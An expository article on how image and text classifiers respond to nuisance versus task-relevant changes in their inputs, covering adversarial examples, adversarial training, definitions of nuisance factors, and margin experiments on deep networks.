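# Nuisance and Task-Relevant Directions in a Neural Network's Input Space

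## Inputs, directions and two ways a classifier can go wrong

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the function's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. A classifier is a network that assigns each input a label from a fixed list, such as "panda" for a photograph or "7" for a handwritten digit.

A nuisance change to an input leaves the correct answer the same, as when a photograph of a panda is darkened slightly. A task-relevant change alters the correct answer, as when someone paints a bus over the panda. The standard that determines the correct answer, usually human judgement, is called the oracle. A good classifier ignores nuisance changes and responds to task-relevant ones, but trained networks often fail at one or both. Explaining these failures requires distinguishing between what matters for the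 correct answer, what happens to predict the label in the training data, and what the network actually responds to. These three can differ even in a classifier that takes only two numbers as input.

### Inputs as points, changes as steps

A neural network takes numbers as input, so an image must be represented as a list of numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 784 pixels each. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) scales each pixel's intensity to lie between 0 and 1. Each image is then a point in a space with 784 axes, one per pixel. Distance and direction work in this space much as they do on graph paper. For example, an all-black image has every coordinate at 0 and an all-white image has every coordinate at 1, so the distance between them is the square root of 784, which is 28.

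Changing an image moves it from one point to another. The step, or perturbation, is also a list of 784 numbers, each giving the change in one pixel. It has a length and a direction, and dividing it by its length leaves a unit vector, a vector of length 1 that records only the direction. Brightening a single pixel is one direction, and brightening the left half of the picture while darkening the right half is another. Any fixed pattern of pixel changes defines a direction, and most such patterns look like television static.

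The length of a step depends on the norm, the formula used to measure it. The Euclidean or ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, so a step of ℓ∞ length 0.1 can change every pixel by 0.1. On MNIST, a step that does so has a Euclidean length of 2.8. An ε-ball around an input is the set of all points within distance ε of it, and under the ℓ∞ norm it is shaped like a box. A norm measures how far the input has moved but not whether the correct answer has changed.

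### How the output responds to a step

Each layer of a network turns the previous list of numbers into a new one, whose entries are the layer's activations. The final list holds one score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the classifier picks the answer with the highest logit. This divides input space into regions, one or more for each answer, which meet at the decision boundary, where the top logits tie. A step in input space can change the logits considerably without crossing the boundary, and so without changing the answer.

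For small steps the useful tool is the Jacobian, J(x), the matrix of derivatives. It has a row for every logit and a column for every input coordinate, and each entry is the rate at which that logit changes as that coordinate changes. Write F for the function from inputs to logits. For a short step of length ε along a unit vector v,

F(x + εv) ≈ F(x) + ε J(x)v.

The product J(x)v is the directional derivative along v, and its length measures how sensitive the logits are in that direction. The same formula works with activations in place of logits. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) applies it to networks that turn images into lists of features. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) starts the step at an intermediate layer of a neutrino physics network. Because J differs from one input to the next, the paper averages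 JᵀJ over 8,000 recorded events to rank directions by their typical effect on the output. The approximation gets worse as the step gets longer, and past a certain length the only reliable way to find the effect is to run the network on the altered input.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, to explain why one direction can matter much more than another. If each pixel changes by ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, every change raises the score. The total increase is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, weights all of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score rises by 3.92. If the changes have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.14, even though each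 pixel still moves by 0.1. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks have the same weakness because they are designed to be nearly linear, which makes them easier to train.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an adversarial example as a test input that someone has modified so that a model misclassifies it or otherwise misbehaves. In the best-known kind, the change is too small for a person to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of two pictures of a panda that look identical, though the network classifies only one of them correctly.

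Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest perturbation that would give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. The search was approximate because the exact problem is hard. On one small MNIST network, perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network, so the difference comes from the direction of the perturbations rather than their size.

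Finding a direction that causes errors takes little computation. The loss, which training tries to lower, measures how poorly the output fits the label. Its gradient with respect to the input shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works. Even so, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of them wrong after a perturbation of ε = 0.25, though people can still read the altered digits easily.

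The usual defence is adversarial training: perturb the training inputs, within a size limit, so as to raise the model's error, then train on the perturbed versions with their original labels. When Goodfellow and his co-authors mixed such inputs into training, a network's error on fast-gradient examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in its standard form,

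min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, y for the label, E for the average over the data and S for the set of allowed perturbations, in their case an ℓ∞ ball. The inner maximum is the attack, which they approximated with many small gradient steps, pulling the result back into the ball after each one. The outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack produced. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

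NIST still counts adversarial training among the few defences that have remained effective, though it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data. Adversarial training also gives every point in the ball the original label, which is correct only if the ball is too small to contain a task-relevant change.

### A classifier with two inputs

An input with two coordinates is enough to illustrate all of this. One coordinate, t, is relevant to the task, and the other, n, is a nuisance. The oracle outputs the sign of t, and the model outputs the sign of a score, a·t + b·n. Because there are only two possible answers, this one score can stand in for the difference between two logits. The score's Jacobian is (a, b) at every point, so the first-order formula is exact, even for long steps.

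Set a = 1 and b = 0. The model's boundary coincides with the oracle's, and the model is right everywhere.

With a = 1 and b = 4, the score at (t, n) = (1, 0) is 1 and the model's answer is correct. If n decreases while t stays fixed, the score is 1 + 4n, so the answer flips once n falls below −0.25. This is excessive sensitivity, in which the model's answer changes even though the correct answer does not. An attacker who can change both coordinates only needs to lower each by just over 0.2. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 0) therefore contains points that the model gets wrong, although the correct answer is plus throughout the ball.

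With a = 0 and b = 1, the model has a different fault, excessive invariance, meaning its output stays the same when the correct answer changes. At (1, 1) the model correctly outputs plus. If t changes to −1, the correct answer becomes minus, but the score is still 1 and the output is still plus. The derivative of the score along t is zero, so changing t by any amount has no effect. The same model flips from plus to minus if n alone changes from 1 to −1, so one model can have both faults.

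A classifier can be excessively invariant even when both its weights are nonzero. With a = 1 and b = 4, the score at (1, 0) is 1, and the score at (−1, 0.5) is −1 + 2 = 1. The score stays at 1 along the straight line between them because the drop in t and the rise in n cancel, but the oracle's label changes from plus to minus. So a model that is too sensitive to n at (1, 0) also does not respond there to a step that reverses the correct answer.

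Blind directions are normal. A network with 784 inputs and ten logits must have, at every point where its Jacobian exists, at least 774 independent directions along which the logits do not change to first order. A good classifier needs many blind directions, because it should ignore most of what can vary in a picture. They are harmful when a task-relevant change lies along one of them.

Ordinary testing would not reveal these failures if t and n had the same sign in every training and test example. A model that uses t alone, one that uses n alone and one that mixes them would all score 100%. In these data n predicts the label perfectly, although the oracle's label does not depend on n. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) analyses a similar task with many dimensions, where one coordinate determines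 the correct answer and the rest align with it only because of how the dataset was curated.

### Four outcomes

Take an input that the model classifies correctly, change it, and compare the model with the oracle. With two possible answers there are four outcomes:

| | Model's answer changes | Model's answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuisance change** (correct answer stays the same) | Excessive sensitivity | Right: the model ignores a nuisance |
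| **Task-relevant change** (correct answer changes) | Right: the model follows the task | Excessive invariance |

The lower left cell needs a qualification when there are more than two possible answers, because the model can change its answer and still be wrong. For example, it might answer 8 after a 3 has been changed into a 5.

Early research on adversarial examples dealt almost entirely with the upper left cell. NIST traces attacks of this kind back to theoretical work in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, well before Szegedy and colleagues found them in deep image networks. A long series of new attacks and defences followed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the lower right cell in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, where they showed that they could change an image's content almost arbitrarily without changing the network's output. They credit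 earlier work with a similar finding, in which a network trained on a synthetic task learned to ignore up to 60% of the meaningful input dimensions with almost no loss of accuracy.

The two faulty cells describe changes, so a single wrongly classified input can belong to either, depending on where the change began. Jacobsen and colleagues made this point in general terms, and the two-coordinate model with a = 1 and b = 4 gives a numerical example. At (1, −1) the score is −3, so the model outputs minus, while the oracle outputs plus. Moving there from (1, 1) changes only n, and the model's output flips when it should stay the same. Moving there from (−1, −1) changes only t, and the output stays minus when it should flip to plus.

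If the change can be any size, finding a case of excessive invariance is trivial. Given a picture of an 8, a picture of any other digit that the model mistakes for an 8 counts as one. Tramèr and colleagues therefore count only changes inside an ε-ball, the same restriction that the older work placed on excessive sensitivity.

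## When a change to an input counts as a nuisance and when as task-relevant

In the two-coordinate classifier, the task depended on only one coordinate, so it was easy to tell a nuisance from a task-relevant change. The pixels of a photograph can't be divided this way. Researchers have defined nuisances for the general case in three main ways, and these definitions give different results even for simple examples.

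### Three definitions

Jacobsen and colleagues call a step d from an input x a nuisance if it leaves the oracle o's output unchanged, so that o(x + d) = o(x). Otherwise they call the step semantic, which means the same as task-relevant. Partly covering an object in a photograph or shifting it sideways is usually a nuisance. The definition doesn't refer to the training data or the model.

In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) define a factor n as a nuisance for the label y if I(n; y) = 0. A factor is a quantity that varies from input to input and affects how the input looks, such as the camera angle. I(n; y) is the mutual information between n and y, the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent.

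They also prove that, for any discrete label y, one can write the input as x = f(y, n) with n independent of y. Every dataset with a discrete label therefore splits into a label and a nuisance, but the split may differ from the one a person would choose. Take the two-coordinate data in which both coordinates always have the same sign, and suppose that their sizes carry no information about the label. Each input is then the label multiplied by a pair of positive sizes. The sizes are the nuisance, and the sign of the second coordinate counts as task-relevant, although the oracle does not use it.

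Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, uses conditional information instead. Let s be the signal, the part of the input that should determine the label y. Then I(n; y | s) is the information n adds about y once s is known. If it is zero, n may still correlate with y, but s accounts for the whole correlation. Rajput calls this case screening. If it is above zero, n has direct influence. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) assumes screening, because it defines inputs as X = T(S, N) and labels as Y = f(S), so N adds no information about Y once S is known.

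A toy language task from *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates the three. Each sentence is a short restaurant review with a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective, such as "the pizza was delicious", and the task is to classify its sentiment. Suppose half the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and 80% of the pizza reviews are positive and 80% of the sushi reviews are negative. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment, so it is a nuisance change by the oracle definition. The word still carries 0.28 bits of information about the label, so it is not a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense. This is a case of screening, because the rest of the sentence determines the sentiment.

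Negation produces the opposite disagreement. Suppose half of the positive reviews pair a plain verb with a positive adjective, and the other half pair a negated verb with a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). Suppose also that half of the negative reviews pair a plain verb with a negative adjective, and the other half pair a negated verb with a positive one. Neither the verb nor the adjective alone gives any information about the sentiment, so both are nuisances by the independence definition. Yet changing either one reverses the correct answer, and once the adjective is known, the verb gives one full bit of information about the sentiment.

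| Factor | Oracle's answer when the factor changes | I(n; y) | I(n; y given s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour, drawn at random for each digit | Stays the same | 0 | 0 |
| "Pizza" or "sushi" | Stays the same | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| Plain or negated verb, evenly mixed | Changes | 0 | 1 bit |
| Factor that helps to set the label in Rajput's linear model | Depends on whether the training labels count as the oracle | Above 0 | Above 0 |

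In the last row, the label is a weighted sum of s, n and random noise, so n directly influences it. Rajput's motivating example is chest X-rays in which scanner artefacts correlate with the diagnosis. If the disease is fully visible and determines the label, the artefacts add no further information about the label. But if the disease shows only faintly and sicker patients tend to go to one particular scanner, that scanner's mark does add information, and the best possible predictor for those data uses it. Whether the mark is still a nuisance depends on where people will use the model, a judgement that Rajput calls "interpretive". He treats the X-ray case as a hypothesis until someone establishes direct influence in real data. This caution matters because his theorem, which puts a lower limit on a trained network's response to n, applies only under direct influence.

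Conditional information also requires someone to decide first what the signal is. In one version of shiftMNIST, a dataset built by Jacobsen and colleagues, each training image of a digit contains one extra pixel whose position reveals the class. If the digit's shape is chosen as the signal s, the pixel adds almost no information about the class and counts as screened, but if the pixel is chosen, the shape adds none and is screened instead. Nothing in the training data favours the first choice over the second. Eisenstein reaches the same conclusion for language, arguing that no definition of a spurious correlation means much without domain knowledge. The oracle definition classifies the pixel correctly because it uses such knowledge from outside the training data.

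### The starting point and the length of a step

Under the oracle definition, whether a change is a nuisance depends on the starting input and the size of the step as well as its direction. In the two-coordinate task, where the oracle gives the sign of t, lowering t by 1 preserves the label at t = 3 but changes it at t = 0.5. Lowering t by 0.2 from t = 0.5 preserves the label. Changing the other coordinate by any amount, from any starting point, also preserves the label, so that whole axis is a nuisance direction. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) analyses a linear model in which the correct answer likewise depends on the input along only one direction, so every step at right angles to that direction preserves the label.

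Pictures offer few such guarantees. Draw a horizontal bar across the middle of a squarish 0, of the kind found on calculator displays, and it becomes an 8. The same bar across the stem of a 7 leaves a 7, because many people write their sevens that way. Tramèr and colleagues therefore define the distance to the nearest change of class separately for each input:

ε*(x) = min { ‖d‖ : o(x + d) is a valid class other than o(x) }.

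Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, found that this distance is related to an image's contrast. They divide the ε-ball around an image into an Oracle-Invariant set, where the label stays the same, and an Oracle-Sensitive set, where it changes. Neither set depends on the model. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they treat every ℓ∞ change of up to 8 as imperceptible and therefore harmless. Changes of 32 are clearly visible and often change the label.

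At a bound of 16, whether a change alters the content of the picture depends on its direction. Random-search attacks tend to leave the content alone, whereas gradient attacks on an adversarially trained network tend to add features of another class. In one example, a frog begins to look like a deer. Standard adversarial training at that bound still trains the network to label this image "frog". Accuracy on unaltered images also suffers, falling from 81.12% to 64.93% for one standard method when the training bound rose from 8 to 16.

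Keeping a perturbation small does not guarantee that an image still fits its original label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the CIFAR-10 attack images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy under such attacks levels off near 90% because some of the ℓ∞-bounded attacks produce images that no longer fit their original labels. The human evaluation was small, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result is a reason to check labels within a perturbation bound instead of assuming they still apply.

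A long straight step can be neither a nuisance nor task-relevant in any useful sense, because most such steps end in no recognisable picture. The midpoint between a photograph of a panda and one of a bus is a double exposure, and most other directions lead to static. Tramèr and colleagues let their oracle assign such inputs to an extra "garbage class". A classifier that must choose from a fixed list has no right answer for them, even though the definition of Jacobsen and colleagues, read literally, would make the destruction of a picture a semantic change, since the answer goes from "panda" to nothing. Tramèr and colleagues therefore do not count unlabelable inputs as cases of excessive invariance, and Addepalli and colleagues place no requirement on the model's output for them.

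### Straight steps and curved transformations

Many familiar nuisances do not follow straight lines in pixel space. Suppose a single white dot on a black background moves one pixel to the right, from pixel A to pixel B, and then one more, to pixel C. If black is 0 and white is 1, the first shift subtracts 1 from A and adds 1 to B, and the second subtracts 1 from B and adds 1 to C. A person would describe both as the same movement, but as vectors they point 120 degrees apart. Applying the first vector twice would leave −1 at A and 2 at B, values that no image can have, instead of moving the dot two pixels. The shifted image also stays at the same Euclidean distance, √2, from the original however far the dot moves.

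Rotating an image also traces a curve in input space. For a very small angle, a straight step along the tangent approximates the rotation well, so we can call the tangent the direction of rotation at that image. The tangent differs between images and changes direction as the rotation proceeds, so a network's Jacobian at x describes the network's response only to very small rotations of x.

The length of a change also matters when the input moves along a curve, as when an image of a 6 is rotated. A small rotation leaves it a 6, a half-turn makes it a 9, and at some angles in between people disagree about the label. Tramèr and colleagues assume only that small rotations preserve the label. Achille and Soatto use rotation as a typical nuisance. A representation f is invariant to rotation if f(g·x) = f(x) for every rotation g, and a digit classifier that met this condition for the full circle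 could not tell a 6 from a 9.

The independence definition does not reveal the problem. Suppose a program rotates each digit by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees and keeps the original label. The angle is independent of the label, so it counts as a nuisance, even though some images labelled 6 now look like 9s.

Choosing other coordinates can straighten such curves. In adversarial spheres, a synthetic task of telling two spheres apart by their radius, Jacobsen and colleagues point out that spherical coordinates put the nuisances in the angles and the semantics in the radius. There is no such formula for photographs. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, instead trains networks to produce natural changes, such as a new background colour behind a digit, controlled by a small set of nuisance parameters. A classifier can then train on these changes, which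 bounded pixel steps would miss.

### One change under two tasks

Eisenstein's reviews have a second label, the target of the review. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" changes the target but not the sentiment, while replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" changes the sentiment but not the target. Whether either edit is a nuisance therefore depends on which label is being predicted. *Visual Representations* (2014) gives an example from vision, where an object recogniser should disregard the camera's position relative to its surroundings but a navigation system has to control it.

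Colour is a nuisance when the task is to tell birds from aeroplanes, but it is sometimes decisive when the task is to name the species. Male northern cardinals are red and females are mostly brown, so some colour changes leave the bird recognisable as a cardinal, while others would make it look like a different species. For naming species, colour in general therefore can't be classed as either a nuisance or task-relevant, but a particular change to a particular photograph usually can.

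*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) describes the same situation for text. It distinguishes features that have no bearing on the label from features the label partly depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. It would be a mistake to require that features of the second kind be independent of the label, or that a model never respond to them.

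Whether a change is a nuisance depends on the task, which causes problems when one network is used for several tasks. *Representation Learning* (2012) notes that it is often difficult to know in advance which variations will matter, and that tasks sharing a set of features may each need a different subset of them. Discarding variation that is a nuisance for one task can therefore remove information that a later task needs.

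For a robot, the "correct answer" is an action. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) changes the robot's camera images while preserving the task state, the success condition and the validity of the demonstrated action. The changes fall into four families, including appearance, lighting and the closeness of distracting objects, each with four levels of severity. The levels are ordered only within a family, so the most severe lighting change may not be as hard as the closest distractor.

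### Relevant, predictive or used

In Jacobsen and colleagues' shiftMNIST, the features that determine the oracle's answer, the features that predict the label and the features the model uses all differ. The oracle classifies each image only by the shape of the digit. In the training images, both the shape and an extra pixel predict the class. A standard network made no errors on those images, but its error rose to 73.8% when the pixel was absent at test time, so it had relied heavily on the pixel. It seems to have made some use of the shape too, since a network that ignored the shape would be wrong about 90% of the time with ten classes.

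Some pairs of terms cause a good deal of confusion because they describe one of these three things but sound as if they describe another. The best-known pair is "robust" and "non-robust" features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to every input. A useful, non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robustly useful.

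These definitions depend on how well a feature predicts the label and on which changes are allowed. The oracle matters only if whoever chooses the allowed changes takes it into account. Suppose t is +1 or −1, n is +0.1 or −0.1, and both always have the same sign as the label, which is also +1 or −1. After scaling, the features t and 10n are equally useful, because each has an average product with the label of 1. If an adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.5, that average falls to 0.5 for t and to 1 − 5 = −4 for 10n, so t is robust and n is not. If the two sizes were exchanged, n would be robust and t would not, even though the oracle ignores n. Tramèr and colleagues call features like n in this second case "overly robust" and report finding them in MNIST. A non-robust feature can likewise be relevant to the task, if it is faint enough for the adversary to overwrite.

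Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definitions are looser than the intuition behind them. The sum of a useless, easily altered feature and a useful, robust one can count as useful and non-robust, even though the part that the adversary exploits predicts nothing. They argue that their experiments rule out this explanation of their results, because classifiers trained on useless features alone would not generalise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) still objects to the word "useful", arguing that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

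A model can also respond to directions that neither change the oracle's label nor predict the label in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the resulting errors "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues also allow for this possibility, and cite adversarial examples constructed to avoid exploiting non-robust features. An adversarial example by itself therefore shows that the model responds to a direction, but not whether that direction predicts the label.

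An "on-manifold" change keeps an input on the manifold, the thin, curved surface on or near which real inputs are thought to lie, and an "off-manifold" change moves it away. In images of handwritten digits, thickening a pen stroke is an on-manifold change, while changing a corner pixel that is black in every training image is an off-manifold one. An on-manifold change may or may not alter the label, since it can turn a 5 into another 5 or into a 6. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) therefore count an on-manifold error as an adversarial example only if the original class is still the most probable one for the altered image.

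Adversarial changes to an input are not always off-manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that attacks constrained to an approximate manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it.

The terms "spurious" and "causal" come closest to describing both whether a feature is task-relevant and whether it predicts the label. In the usual causal sense, a spurious feature predicts the label in the data, but changing the feature would not change the label. It is a predictive nuisance, like the word "pizza". A randomly coloured background is a nuisance but not spurious, because it doesn't predict the label.

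*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) turns the idea into a requirement that a model's prediction stay the same when someone intervenes on the spurious factor alone. The paper warns that a training method suited to one causal structure may fail under another. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests, which change something that should have no causal effect on the label, and sensitivity tests, which make roughly the smallest change that should flip the label. A model that passes only the invariance tests could be ignoring its input entirely.

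### What can stand in for the oracle

All of this depends on an oracle that may be vague, costly or unavailable. People disagree about how to label badly written digits, and nobody can ask a person about each of the millions of altered images that adversarial training generates. Tramèr and colleagues concede that the broad definition of an adversarial example is hard to work with for this reason. They also prove that finding a distance measure that always agrees with the oracle is as hard as solving the classification task.

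One practical test is to show the changed image to a panel of people. The change counts as task-relevant if more than 70% of them agree on a label that differs from the original. This happened for 0% of unaltered digits, so ordinary disagreement is not counted as a change of class. However, the test leaves some images undecided. If 60% of the panel see a 5 where the original was a 3, the change does not count as task-relevant, although it would under a simple majority rule. Any reported result therefore has to include the threshold, and an undecided image is poor evidence that a model is either too sensitive to nuisance changes or too insensitive to task-relevant ones.

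Addepalli and colleagues needed oracle labels during training, so they used substitutes. To generate harmless changes, they raised the model's error while penalising a learned measure of visual difference. For harmful changes, they used large gradient-based attacks on the model being trained and took its own predictions in place of the oracle's. This avoids the need for an oracle but is partly circular, because the model helps define the standard it is supposed to meet. The learned measure separated harmless from harmful changes when it came from an adversarially trained network, but not when it came from the standard network used in earlier work.

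A dataset with a known generating process removes the need for human judgement. Stutz and colleagues generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with random shifts, shears, changes of scale and rotations. The program that draws each image takes the class, typeface and transformation as separate inputs, so one can change the nuisances while holding the class fixed. In principle, the generating process also determines the probability of each class given an image, which can serve as the oracle. Handwriting and faces have no known generating process, so they trained generative networks to approximate one, but some of the resulting images fell outside the real distribution.

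Knowing how an image was generated does not always settle whether a change to it is a nuisance or task-relevant. The rotations in this dataset run up to 90 degrees either way, and an H on its side looks much like an I with serifs. The program still records the class as H, but a person might well read the image as I. A change can therefore leave the recorded class the same even if that class is no longer the most probable one for the finished image. Stutz and colleagues' definition of adversarial examples requires the class to remain the most probable one.

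## How networks learn to ignore directions that say nothing about the label

In most training sets, many directions in input space carry no information about the label. Researchers test whether trained networks ignore these directions by measuring how far an input has to move in a chosen set of directions before the network's prediction changes.

### Margin in a subspace

A subspace S consists of some chosen directions and all their combinations. The margin of an input x in S is the length of the shortest step within S that changes the model's decision:

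margin(x, S) = min { ‖d‖₂ : d is in S and c(x + d) ≠ c(x) },

where c(x) is the model's answer for x. Tramèr and colleagues' distance to the nearest change of class has a similar form, but it depends on the oracle's answer instead of the model's.

For a linear model with score w·x, the margin is |w·x| divided by the length of the part of w that lies in S. In the two-coordinate model with a = 1 and b = 4, the score at the point (1, 0) is 1, and the margin is 1 along t, 0.25 along n, and 0.24 if both coordinates can change. Allowing more directions can only shorten the margin. A long margin means the model's answer hardly depends on the directions in S.

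Deep networks have no such formula for the margin. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, estimated margins with DeepFool, confining every step to S. DeepFool replaces the network near the current point with its first-order approximation, steps to the approximate boundary, and repeats until the network's answer changes. Because the total step does change the answer, its length is an upper bound on the true margin. They also let pixels leave their legal range, because they wanted to measure distances rather than produce plausible pictures.

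### One informative direction in a hundred

They began with artificial data, where they knew which direction carried the label. They generated 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. A point's position along one direction, u, depended only on its label, and the other 99 coordinates were random noise with a standard deviation of 1. They randomly rotated the whole dataset so that u did not line up with any single input coordinate. They then trained a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer, with ten hidden layers of 500 units. The network classified the test points perfectly. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the same kind of data.

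| Directions allowed | Deep network: median margin | Deep network: 5th to 95th percentile | Logistic regression: median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| u alone | 2.50 | 1.74 to 3.22 | 2.49 |
| All 99 directions at right angles to u | 12.36 | 4.85 to 31.60 | 38.3 |
| 3 directions at right angles to u | 102.0 | 30.68 to 229.5 | 192.98 |
| 3 random directions | 27.90 | 17.21 to 80.61 | 12.08 |

To change the deep network's answer, a step confined to three uninformative directions typically has to be about 41 times as long as a step along u. If the step can use all 99, the ratio drops to about 5, because the network responds very weakly to each direction and the step can combine these responses.

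The ratios are more reliable than the distances. The paper's printed definition puts the two classes at +5 and −5 along u, so a boundary halfway between them would be 5 away from each point, not 2.5. Presumably the experiment used points at ±2.5. Either way, all four margins come from the same network, so they can be compared.

The last row shows how easily a poor choice of directions can hide the effect. A random three-dimensional subspace is nearly at right angles to u. In 100 dimensions, the part of u that lies in the subspace has a typical length of √(3/100), or 0.17, so a step of length 1 in the subspace can move the input by 0.17 along u. A linear classifier that used only u would therefore have a margin of about 2.5/0.17, or 14, which is close to the logistic regression's 12. (The paper says that the margin in a random subspace scales as √(S/D), where S and D are the dimensions of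 the subspace and the whole space, but its formula for linear classifiers implies the inverse.) Nearly every random subspace contains a similar small share of u, so someone who measured only random subspaces would get moderately long margins everywhere and have no reason to suspect that one direction mattered far more than the rest.

A short calculation in the paper's appendix explains why the margins at right angles to u are long but finite. It considers one training step of a linear classifier whose weights start at zero. Each example adds its input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. Along u, all N contributions have the same sign and add up to Nε, where ε is the size of the feature. Along a noise direction, their signs are random, so they mostly cancel and leave about σ√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The leftover weight is then σ/(ε√N) times the useful one, or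 1/500 for N = 10,000, ε = 5 and σ = 1. The classifier therefore comes to ignore the noise without anything having to identify it as noise. More data reduces the leftover response but never removes it, so the margins stay finite.

In the same kind of three-dimensional subspace, the deep network's margins ranged from about 31 to 230, while those of logistic regression ranged from 185 to 201. A curved boundary would produce the wider spread, though even a linear classifier's margins vary somewhat.

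### Coarse and fine detail in images

Nobody knows in advance which directions in a photograph's input space carry information about the label. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the directions of the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns are broad gradations of light and dark, and high-frequency patterns are fine detail. The researchers grouped neighbouring frequencies into bands, from coarsest to finest, and measured the margins of test images in each band.

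On MNIST and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), margins were short at low frequencies and long at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were fairly even across the spectrum, which suggests that the network used fine detail as well as coarse. When random directions replaced the wave patterns, the differences between bands disappeared, as expected from the artificial data.

The long margins at high frequencies might have come from the data or from the design of the networks. All the networks were convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image, and this design might make them insensitive to fine detail whatever the data. To find out which, the researchers swapped low and high frequencies in every image and trained the same architectures from scratch. The swap is reversible, so it loses no information, and it preserves the distance between any two images. If the architecture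 alone had been responsible, the long margins would have stayed at high frequencies. On MNIST and ImageNet, they moved to low frequencies, although the new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one. On CIFAR-10, the original margins were too even across frequencies for the swap to show much.

Accuracy on MNIST barely changed, going from 99.35% to 99.34% for LeNet, an early convolutional network. On ImageNet, it fell from 76.15% to 68.12% for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. The architecture may account for part of that drop, but it is unclear how much, because the researchers also stopped the ImageNet run early and did not tune it.

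The swap shows that the data strongly influence the margins, but not which property of the data is responsible. Natural images vary much more at low frequencies than at high ones, and the swap moves this variation along with the label information. Another of their experiments suggests that information isn't the whole explanation. A ResNet-18 trained on MNIST with the low frequencies filtered out reached 98.71% accuracy, so fine detail alone is almost enough to tell the digits apart. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary MNIST scored only 15.73% on the filtered images. It had apparently relied on the low frequencies and made little use of the rest, so a long margin doesn't prove that a direction is uninformative.

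### Taking the information away

Since the CIFAR-10 networks did use high frequencies, the researchers could test whether removing the information there would also remove the sensitivity to those frequencies. They kept only the lowest 16 by 16 frequencies of each 32 by 32 image, then trained a DenseNet-121, another deep convolutional network, on the filtered images. Its margins at high frequencies became long. It scored 89.67% on the original images, only about 3 points below the 93.03% of a network trained on them.

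By contrast, the DenseNet-121 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 scored only 27.45% on filtered images. Filtering moves an image along high-frequency directions. This network has decision boundaries nearby in those directions, while the network trained on filtered images does not. The loss of accuracy depends on the architecture, as a ResNet-18 scored 46.99% and a VGG-19 scored 61.4%. The experiment is an extreme case of uninformative directions, because the filtered training images do not vary at all at high frequencies.

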